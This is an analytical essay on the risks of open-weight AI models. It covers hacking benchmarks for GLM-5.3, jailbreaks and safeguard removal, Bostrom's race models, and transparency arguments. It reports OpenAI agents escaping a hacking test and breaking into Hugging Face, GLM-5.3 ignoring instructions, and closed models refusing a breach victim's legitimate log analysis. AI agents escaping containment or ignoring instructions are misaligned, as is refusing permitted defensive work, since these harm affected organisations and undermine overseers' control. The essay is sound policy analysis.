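GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has become the main test case for these ideas. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai had trained the model to do this by letting it practise in controlled environments. During the delay, selected security partners could use the model while the company strengthened its safeguards. The reporters Baptista and Chen quoted an observer who believed that Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly give safety as a reason for delaying weights. The delay was a form of responsible disclosure, but it was shorter than the month or so that security researchers often allow for a single flaw.

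Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release in April because of its hacking ability. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the figures. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit (a working attack) for known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%). On 100 tasks involving open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program's execution in 4%, Mythos Preview in 6%, and GLM-5.2, the previous version, in none. One researcher also set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that reads files from a visitor's computer.

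Fasano and colleagues cite the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports a similar finding from the security firm Irregular, which ran the model through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it still trailed the leading models.

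Evidence from just before the release had looked much more reassuring. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint American and British government test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, and suggests from the results that the alarm might exceed the threat. Kimi failed to run code of its own choosing on any of the 41 tasks in the Chrome benchmark, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20. But the test covered a different and apparently weaker model, and a single release can make an estimate of marginal risk for open models in general out of date.

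Fasano and colleagues objected most to GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. However, CAISI noted in its report on GLM-5.2 that such tests measure resistance to cleverly worded prompts, and that people who run an open model themselves can get round its safeguards however well it resists. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. Stronger safeguards might therefore have stopped casual users, but would have done little to stop an organised criminal group.

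### After the release

The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert thought the warnings were exaggerated. In early October he wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos and its weights had been public for over a month, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April, security incidents would have increased, but the world would have been "more or less fine". He contrasted this with the podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement in April that the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states.

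A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". By the end of the month, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but said he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word, and he expected a costly change in how the software industry works.

Black October doesn't settle the argument. People usually disclose a flaw so that its maker will fix it, so a surge of disclosures could mean that defenders are finding flaws before attackers do. An attack also takes more than a flaw. Lambert describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to make a web page that could steal files from any Firefox user who opened it. A criminal would still have to get Firefox users to visit the page before they installed a fix.

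The security researcher Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that tests models for hacking ability, thinks AI has helped defenders more than attackers so far, partly because it lets them fix bugs in bulk. But he expects governments to train open models such as GLM and Kimi further, into what ChinaTalk calls "billion-dollar cyber weapons". If he is right, the defenders' advantage could be temporary, and open weights would help states that have skilled hackers but haven't built a leading model.

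Anthropic's experience supports the view that defenders can gain a lot from a powerful model. Fasano and colleagues write that the organisations given early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and they accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. But Mythos Preview was a closed model that Anthropic shared with organisations it had chosen, so the result is good evidence for giving defenders strong models early and much weaker evidence for giving the same models to everyone.

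### Hugging Face's open-model defence

The best argument for using open models in defence comes from a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts many of them. In July 2026 AI agents got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software. Over a weekend they collected credentials and spread through several internal computer clusters. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's and had escaped from a test of their hacking ability.

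Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstruct what the intruders had done. It first tried closed models through their commercial services, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim investigating an attack from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, running on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. The stolen credentials in the log never left its systems.

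So the closed models' safeguards hindered the victim, while the attacking agents weren't bound by any usage policy. The early arguments for secrecy didn't include this drawback of closed development. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Closed developers could fix part of the problem by lifting the filters for verified defenders. This would help a large company that had registered in advance more than a small, unregistered firm that discovers an intruder on a Saturday night. Any customer would still have to send its sensitive logs to someone else.

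The case is also weaker support for releasing the most capable models than it first appears. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse the attack, even though it scored zero on Anthropic's test of taking over open-source programs. Reading a log is probably easier than breaking into a browser. If much defensive work is like reading logs, defenders could get a good deal of the benefit from open models that are fairly poor at attacking. But to find unknown flaws before attackers do, defenders need a model about as good as the attackers'.

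### The open letter and the money

A week after Hugging Face published its account, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and Hugging Face, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The American government was then considering a ban on Chinese models. The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition, arguing that attackers will use advanced AI whatever the law says, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can suffer breaches or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open weights, they argue, many more people can look for faults and develop safeguards.

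This is a good argument about software, where someone can fix a fault that many people can see. The signatories don't discuss biology. They want protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms", which is reasonable when people can repair the damage after the first demonstration but would be a terrible rule for a pandemic.

Many of the signatories would profit from what they recommend. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the model developers on the original list, including Meta and Mistral, all publish weights already. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run models themselves, and Hugging Face's business depends on downloadable models. On the other side, Anthropic sells access to closed models, so a free model that can do similar work is an obvious threat to it. Four days before the letter, SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted a post in which David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the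 leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition".

Commercial interest doesn't predict everyone's position. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, joined the letter within days, while Anthropic did not. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the company believed in access, but Fortune (2026) noted that he did not directly oppose the ban. Three weeks later he warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

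Anthropic's measurements of GLM-5.3 are fairly reliable despite its stake in the matter, because CAISI and Irregular reached similar conclusions. Its judgment that the release has significantly strengthened malicious actors is less well supported. A test in a closed laboratory can measure what a model can do, but the model's effect on crime depends on who uses it and for what.

### Novices in the laboratory

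Goertzel and Pitt described terrorist groups as making little use of dangerous public knowledge. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, these groups can get the knowledge but can't apply it. The worry is that AI will supply the missing skill by explaining each step to a beginner and working out why an experiment failed.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory, with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether people completed the tasks. The two groups had started out about equally inexperienced, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale covering skills such as pipetting, growing cells and cloning DNA.

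*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), from the same month, reports the opposite result for work done on a computer. Novices with AI help answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for those with only internet access. On one coding task, their average score was 0.78, against 0.17 for the others. The exception was a set of long-form virology questions, where AI made no real difference.

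Together, the studies suggest that the models contained plenty of useful knowledge but couldn't give users the manual skill that laboratory work requires. If so, Goertzel and Pitt's observation still held for biology in mid-2025, at least for beginners.

The laboratory trial is not much more reassuring. With 153 people in two groups, it could reliably detect only a fairly large effect. If half of each group had succeeded at a task, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about 16 percentage points. The models used are also well over a year old, and newer ones may be much better at diagnosing a failed experiment from a description or a photograph.

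The participants may also have been the wrong people to worry about. Someone with almost no laboratory experience is probably below the Goldilocks zone, since even excellent instructions aren't enough for him. A disaffected biology student with two years of laboratory practice is closer to it. He already has the manual skill and may lack only the specialist knowledge, which the computer-based study found models can supply. The trial's result for novices is therefore weak evidence about how much a model would help him.

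### Releases that nobody can take back

The operator of a closed model can still act when it discovers misuse. Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts (Newsroom America, 2026). Z.ai can do the same for customers who use GLM-5.3 on its servers, but not for people who run downloaded copies.

Vonk, who usually argues for running models at home, notes that this danger comes from the same permanence he likes about them. Nobody can take away a model on his own machine, raise its price or quietly change it. This permanence also helped Hugging Face, because no provider could cut it off from GLM-5.2 halfway through the investigation.

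The permanence of a release is also a problem when nobody intends harm. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, and a corrected version would not help people who kept the old one. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the remedy for accidents is usually to fix the technology itself, which its developer can do before publication. Delaying release therefore helps more against accidents than against attackers, who will remove any safeguards the developer adds.

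The permanence of a release matters less if the rest of the world can adapt. Suppose a released model can find 1,000 unknown flaws in widely used software, and defenders use the same model to fix a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. About 260 flaws are left after six months and 70 after a year. The model is as capable as before, but it has fewer flaws to exploit. Real progress would be slower and messier, because programmers keep writing new flaws, attackers may improve the model, and some hospitals and factories run machines that nobody updates. Even so, defenders can reduce the danger without recalling any copies of the model.

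Defenders with early access to a closed model have some time to fix the flaws it finds before a comparable model is free to download. According to AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, open models trail the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. Attackers who later use the open model can't exploit flaws that defenders have already fixed.

There is no equivalent in biology. If a released model could guide a moderately skilled person through making a dangerous virus, defenders with the same model could not remove the weakness the virus exploits from the human population. Better vaccines, air filtration and disease monitoring would help, but they take years and a lot of money, and the model would be available the whole time. A few months' delay before release therefore does much less good here. Before releasing such a model, a developer would need to be confident that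 almost nobody would both want to use it this way and be able to.

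## Competition and the time that caution needs

A developer may need time to finish the safety work on a system before a rival builds a similar one without doing that work. Bostrom's main worry about openness was that it would take this time away. If all developers have the same algorithms, or even the same source code, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them are close behind the leader.

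### Six more months

Bostrom gives the example of an advanced AI that is otherwise fully working, but whose developers need six more months to design, build and test the part that keeps it under control. Some control methods may depend on the details of the finished system, so nobody could do this work earlier. A team with a two-year lead could do the work and still be a year and a half ahead, but a team with a two-month lead would be four months behind when it finished, and somebody less careful may have launched first. Bostrom expected that a large enough pool of close competitors would contain at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. A larger pool would also find it harder to agree to wait.

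Making a system safe can also make it perform worse. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a short lead would be overtaken if it used the slower system, but one with a long lead could use it for a while and take the time to find a better method or negotiate an agreement that stops anyone from launching the unsafe version.

On a small scale, users already switch from closed models to open ones. Hugging Face did so when closed models refused its requests. Price matters too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long simulated attack at roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. If safeguards added much to a closed developer's running costs, they would add to a price that is already higher.

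### Who has the last idea

Openness could also change who wins the race. Bostrom illustrates this with a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. Building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher comes up with any given idea at an average rate of *r* per year. A lone researcher who works for *y* years finds a particular idea with probability

*p* = 1 − e<sup>−*ry*</sup>,

and a group of *n* researchers finds it with probability

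*q* = 1 − e<sup>−*nry*</sup>.

Each needs all *k* ideas to build the AI, so their chances of building it are *p<sup>k</sup>* and *q<sup>k</sup>*, and the group's advantage is (*q*/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Bostrom gives no figures, so the results below assume that *ry* is 0.1 and the group has ten members.

| Ideas still missing | Lone researcher's chance | Group's chance | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
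| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 times |
| 2 | 0.9% | 40% | 44 times |
| 3 | 0.09% | 25% | 293 times |
| 5 | 0.0008% | 10% | about 13,000 times |

Under perfect secrecy, every project has to find all five ideas itself, and a lone researcher has practically no chance. Under openness, everyone shares the ideas found so far and competes to find the last one. A group of ten people is then only 6.6 times as likely to succeed as one person.

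The difference is larger still when there are many lone researchers. If only one idea is missing, ten people working separately have a 63% chance that at least one of them finds it, the same as a group of ten. If five ideas are missing and nobody shares, the chance that any of them finds all five is below 0.01%, against 10% for the group. Secrecy therefore favours a few large organisations, which outsiders at least know about, while openness gives a real chance to any number of small ones, and a single Dr. Amoral among them is enough to create the danger Alexander describes.

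This holds only if the world already has plenty of computing power and lacks just an algorithm. If computing power is scarce, Bostrom expected openness to have nearly the opposite effect, because among developers with equal algorithms the one with the most hardware wins. The present looks more like this second case. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A person working alone who found the missing algorithm would still need somebody with a data centre to run it.

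### A model of the race

In their 2013 paper *Racing to the Precipice*, Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman had already studied the pressure to cut corners. In their model, each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.3, there is a 70% chance of disaster.

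A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, so at an enmity of 1 a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second-place team can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*. Winning this way is worth about *s* − *d* to that team, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win, so it does better to overtake whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most *d*/*e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

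At an enmity of 1, the level of care the leader can take equals its lead, *d*. This formula expresses Bostrom's argument about openness, because anything that shrinks *d* reduces the winner's safety by the same proportion. The next table gives the average chance of disaster at that level of enmity.

| Teams | Range of capability | No team knows any capability | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
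| 2 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 75% | 83% |
| 10 | 0 to 1 | 90% | 91% |

The second row roughly shows what happens when developers publish their science and so become more alike. The third row adds competitors, as openness also does.

The last column is worse than the one before it in every row, which is the paper's most surprising result. Bostrom cites it as a reason for caution about publishing even what a system can do. In this model, openness about capabilities helps nobody to build anything, but it makes the race more dangerous because only a team that can see the others knows exactly how much safety it would have to give up to win.

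I don't put much weight on this as a case for hiding capabilities. At an enmity of 1, the figures in the last column are the same if each team knows only its own capability. The harm comes from a team learning how strong it is, and real developers test their own systems anyway. The model also assumes that one team wins everything, that teams choose their safety level once, and that more safety always reduces speed at a fixed rate.

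Openness could also help by reducing enmity, the *e* in the formula. Bostrom thought that developers who expected to share in the benefits of AI even if they lost would have less reason to put speed ahead of safety. In the model, if openness halved both the leader's lead and the enmity, the leader could maintain exactly the same level of safety as before.

For that to work, rivals have to believe the promise to share. Bostrom points out that a project can avoid most of the danger by being open early and closing later, since early results would have spread by the end anyway. Sutskever recommended much the same to OpenAI's founders in 2016. But a developer that keeps the option of closing hasn't committed to sharing when it matters most, so its rivals have little reason to relax.

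### Hibbard's reply

These arguments matter most if a lead of a few months can decide the future, as it might in a fast takeoff. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) disagreed with Alexander and argued that a fast takeoff is unlikely. He expected the first human-level AI to need computing power that only a few institutions have. It would already be using that power fairly efficiently, so neither its hardware nor its efficiency would have much room to improve suddenly. To become more intelligent, it would also need more knowledge, which it would have to get by interacting with the world.

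Hibbard also argued from biology. Mammal brains differ in volume by a factor of 10,000, but the diameter of their neural network (roughly, how many connections separate its most distant parts) stays at about 2.6 because larger brains have more connections per neuron. If AI works like a brain, each added neuron would require more connections than the last, which would make explosive growth difficult.

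He concluded from this that a project needing enormous computing power and constant contact with the world is hard to hide. Open source might help Dr. Amoral start one, but governments could detect it with AI's help and stop it if the public demanded it.

Hibbard was right that hardware would keep most people out, but less right that it would hold back growth. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the rate at which the world adds AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. If that continued for five years, the rate would be about a hundred times what it is now. Better algorithms can also make a model more capable on the same hardware, and they could arrive faster than he allowed for if AI systems do more of the research. The comparison with brains doesn't help much here, because nobody has to wire an artificial network like a mammal's brain.

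So far progress has been fast but not explosive. AISI says that two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen since it began testing in 2023. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's general index. Competitors have still followed within months, which would not happen in a fast takeoff but might happen in the months before one.

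His claim about detection is only partly convincing. It is not hard to hide what a model can do, even if the large data centre running it is hard to hide. The hardware that would reveal a secret project is needed mostly for training, so neither its cost nor the risk of detection would stop a Dr. Amoral who had downloaded the weights of a trained model.

Hibbard also expected the early leaders to pull further ahead, because intelligence would earn money and money would buy more intelligence. If so, a leader would have more and more time for caution.

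### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers can check part of this by measuring how long open-weight models take to catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares an open model with the first publicly sold closed model that scored as high on a general index of ability. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were released on 4 November 2026, it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from 64 days earlier. It was still the best open model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open models were between 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) behind when they were released.

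Epoch AI has a separate index for hacking. In October, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was the best open model on it. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

AISI ran two kinds of tests of its own in July. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from those a technically minded beginner could solve to those that need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the second, models had to carry out long attacks on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers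 the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, and because a model can get stuck through poor planning as well as lack of hacking skill. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |
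| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | General | Average since January | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |

The estimates of the lag differ partly because they measure different abilities, and open models seem to be further behind at hacking than in general. They also use different dates. AISI compares release dates, while Barry counts back from October, when the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month. Counted from its release, GLM-5.3's lag would probably fall within AISI's range.

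The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that used 17 sets of tests, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model towards a public test, deliberately or not, so public tests may make open models look better than they are. Two indexes from the same company can also disagree. Kimi K3.1 Pro is level with Fable 5.1 in Raschka's figures, but Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that it beat Fable 5.1 by 55 to 53 on the other index, where only one closed model was ahead of it.

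All these estimates leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the true lead longer than outsiders can measure.

There is no clear sign of the leaders pulling away, as Hibbard expected. On Epoch AI's general index, open models lagged closed ones by an average of three months in an earlier estimate and four in 2026. In hacking, the lag shrank from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the lag had broadly held since July. On three new simulated networks, Kimi matched a closed model from June.

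### Room for a pause

Six months of safety work, as in Bostrom's example, would use up most or all of a lead of this size. If the best closed developer stopped today and the makers of open models kept up their pace, they would match it in general ability after about three months, with half the safety work still to do. But they might slow down too if they rely on learning from the leader's models, since they would have less to learn from once it stopped releasing new ones. The Decoder has suggested that distillation, training one model on another's outputs, may help explain the results of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3.

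But a leading company's nearest rivals don't publish their weights either. In late October, according to Mantell and Stewart, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. All three companies had withheld their models' weights, yet none led another by more than three points. If every open model disappeared tomorrow, a company that paused for six months would still expect to lose its place. Bostrom's argument is therefore a good reason to worry about the race, but today it is a fairly weak reason to close open models. Years of published research may have helped make the race this close, but withholding weights now wouldn't undo that.

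Two pauses at OpenAI in 2026 unintentionally tested how much room there is for caution. On 18 August, the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. Then a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It described this second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. OpenAI's most advanced training now runs without a live internet connection.

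The two pauses total about 25 days, roughly a quarter of the lead that Raschka measured over the best open model. Three weeks after the second pause ended, OpenAI still shared first place on Epoch AI's index. A company can evidently stop for a few weeks in a very close race without dropping out of it. This is encouraging, because Bostrom feared that a leader in a tight race might be unable to pause at all.

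This evidence is limited, though. The August pause covered only part of the training. A pause also delays future models rather than the ones already on sale, so its effect on competition would appear later. By 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the best closed model on Raschka's index, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether the pauses had anything to do with that. Most importantly, OpenAI could deal with its problem in days, and nobody knows whether it would have waited six months to deal with a harder one while Anthropic and Google carried on.

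If all the leading developers paused together, none would lose its place. Hibbard's point about computing power is relevant because few organisations can afford to train a leading model, and an agreement among a few is easier to reach and check. Open models increase the number of parties that would have to agree, including several Chinese companies. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that this need not be an obstacle. If the United States and China both made leading open models, each would give up something comparable by pausing, and China would have less reason to suspect that American proposals were meant to cripple its industry.

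That may well make an agreement easier to sign, though the agreement could cover only the training of new models, not what people do with models they have already downloaded.

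## Openness as a check on developers

Extra time makes AI safer only if the developer who gets it uses it well. Advocates of openness point out that outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer working in secret is careful or even honest. They also argue that openness leads to better AI and spreads control of it.

### AI builders as humanity's agents

Hibbard's *Open Source AI* (2008) begins with modern societies' reliance on specialists who act on behalf of others. Officials make laws for citizens, and executives run companies for shareholders. These agents may serve themselves at the expense of the people they represent. The usual way to prevent this is to let those people see what the agents are doing.

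Hibbard argued that the designers of superhuman AI, and the people who control the money and machines for it, are agents for the whole of humanity whether they like it or not, because their decisions will affect everyone. The law gives them no duty to the public, so they may feel no need to consider its interests. Even those who do will be under great temptation, he argued, because he expected superhuman AI to do every job better than people can, which would make its owners very rich and leave most others with no way to earn a living. He wanted law and public opinion to recognise AI builders as humanity's agents, and he thought keeping them honest would then require transparency, including an open-source design.

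He accepted that secrecy about nuclear and biological weapons has arguably been good for humanity. But the elites who hold those secrets have a reason not to use the weapons, because they would destroy productive capacity and lose their legitimacy if they did. A small group that used AI selfishly would gain power without these losses, and could also use the AI to stop anyone else from developing AI.

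In 2016 Hibbard turned this argument on Alexander's parable, in which the world is safe if Dr. Good finishes before Dr. Amoral. He asked, "how do we know 'Dr. Good' really is good?" His example was Volkswagen, which had used trade secrecy to hide what its emissions software did. The next year he refused to sign the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of 23 guidelines for the field. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, objected that the principles called for AI to respect human values without explaining what should happen when people's values conflict, so the public would have to trust a technological elite to settle that. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, has a similar complaint about today's laboratories. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) argues that "good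 intentions are not a governance system", though he accepts that many of the laboratories' leaders are thoughtful people.

Hibbard also helped to start a petition. The article that launched it, *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues, 2016), calls for transparency about what AI is used for and how it works. One of its main concerns is that companies, which already pay to put messages in free internet services, could use an AI that talks as well as a person to hide those messages in ordinary conversation. People could resist this if they knew an AI was doing it, and they could press for treaties if they knew how armies were using AI.

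The best reply to the case for publishing designs is that the public can monitor developers without them. Shareholders read a company's accounts but don't get the keys to its safe. Half of what the petition asks for is transparency about what AI is used for, which doesn't require anyone to publish a design. Even the Volkswagen case is weak support for publishing code. Researchers exposed the company by measuring exhaust from its cars on the road, without seeing the software. The software detected the official laboratory test and kept emissions low only then, so the researchers needed a car they could test under their own conditions.

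Downloadable weights let outsiders examine a model for themselves. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* notes that people running an open model can stay on one version and inspect its behaviour, while the operator of a closed model can change it between tests. But weights don't show what a company uses its AI for, and the company may be running a stronger model in private. Lawfare reports that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July included one that OpenAI had not yet released. Publishing the weights of every model OpenAI sold would not have let outsiders inspect that one.

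### Many readers and unreadable weights

Goertzel and Pitt applied to AI the open-source programmers' saying "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". They argued that a closed project rarely gets as much criticism as public code, and that outside theorists can't find specific flaws in a design they haven't seen. Hibbard had made the same point in 2008 about Yudkowsky's hope for a provably friendly AI. He doubted that a proof was possible, since intentions matter only through actions and nobody can prove what an AI's actions will achieve in the physical world. Even if someone produced a proof, he argued, it might contain errors, which mathematicians are best able to find after it is published. People would also need to see the design to check that it met the proof's conditions.

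The usual evidence for this argument is Linux, an open-source operating system. Linux runs on over 96% of the million busiest servers and all of the 500 fastest supercomputers, according to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. This shows that open code can be very good, but not that enough people read all of it. In 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a small open-source program for keeping logs, put governments and banks around the world at risk, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026). The faulty code had been public for eight years.

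Nobody can check a trained model by reading it, because its weights are billions of numbers. Outsiders have to experiment on it, and what they can learn depends on their access. The table lists some findings from the experiments described earlier on changing models' behaviour.

| Finding | Access the researchers had |
|---|---|
| Training on insecure code makes a model misbehave on other subjects (Betley and colleagues) | A fine-tuning service for a closed model |
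| A few internal features strongly control that misbehaviour (Wang and colleagues) | OpenAI's access to its own model |
| Similar features exist in four other models (Vetter and colleagues) | Open weights |
| A model that has lost its good conduct relearns it faster than it first learned it (Huang and colleagues) | Open weights |
| A model that never saw text about biological threats is slow to learn it later (O'Brien and colleagues) | Control of the whole training run |

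Without open weights, outsiders would therefore have had to take OpenAI's word for what goes on inside a misaligned model. But the most surprising finding in the table required only a customer's access to a closed model, and the one most useful to developers of open models required much more than finished weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list 16 unsolved problems in making open models safer, and argue that openness about research, methods and evaluations is needed as well as open weights.

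Closed models can also be hard for outsiders to test because their safeguards work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks, so SaferAI could measure how dangerous it was. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. The refusals are good news about the public version of Claude, but because of them the testers learned less about what the model could do without its safeguards.

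Bostrom pointed out that openness might speed up work on a system's capabilities as well as its safety, since outsiders can contribute to neither while the system is secret. He gave two reasons why safety might gain more. Developers get plenty of objective feedback on what a system can do but much less on whether it is safe, so they can fool themselves about safety more easily and need outside critics more. Safety also benefits everyone, which gives disinterested outsiders relatively more reason to work on it than a company has. An exceptionally altruistic and careful group might lose its focus by letting others in, but Bostrom added that most groups will probably think they are exceptional whether or not they are.

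The many-readers argument is weaker for open models than for Linux because finding a fault does not stop malicious users from exploiting it. Linux users have good reason to install a corrected version, but a malicious user of an open model will keep the faulty one and may learn from the published fault how to do more harm.

### Openness changes what people build

Goertzel (2016) argued in *Transparent AGI* that openness affects an AGI's design as well as who has access to it. He therefore thought it was a mistake to compare one design in good hands with the same design in bad hands, as the case for secrecy usually does. He accepted that any particular AGI might be safer with a well-chosen group than with the whole world, depending on how good the group was, how many capable but malicious or irresponsible people there were, how much computing power the AGI needed, and whether outsiders would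 start a fight over the secret. But he expected an open project to produce a more robust and beneficial AGI, because it would attract a greater variety of clever people and no company's commercial goals would bias their thinking. An elite group that thought it could do better could still copy the public code and improve it on its own.

He then compared three risks. A malicious group could get an AGI and do harm with it, a group with broadly good aims could get one and make a mistake, or a group with narrow aims, such as profit or national security, could cause a disaster without meaning to. Openness probably makes harm by a malicious group more likely. But if closed development produces a worse AGI, it increases the other two risks, especially the one from narrow aims. Goertzel suggested that a decision tree might help, but he gave no figures. The table uses made-up figures and treats the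 risks as independent.

| Cause of disaster | Closed | Open, same design | Open, better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious group | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| Group with good aims | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Group with narrow aims | 25% | 25% | 8% |
| At least one of them | 30% | 43% | 28% |

With these figures, openness looks much worse than closed development if the design stays the same and slightly better if the design improves. Goertzel was therefore right that comparing a fixed design in different hands can give the wrong answer. But his conclusion depends on how much the design improves and how dangerous the malicious group is. In this example, closed development is better if openness raises the malicious risk above about 23%.

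Openness could also make the design worse. Bostrom worried that open projects grow like coral reefs, with people adding to what already exists, and so settle for a fairly good design when a patient search would have found a better one. He thought loosely connected groups might also prefer to build separate modules. That could be a serious drawback for a friendly design, because a detachable goal module is the easiest kind to replace. Bostrom considered these effects too uncertain to count for much in either direction.

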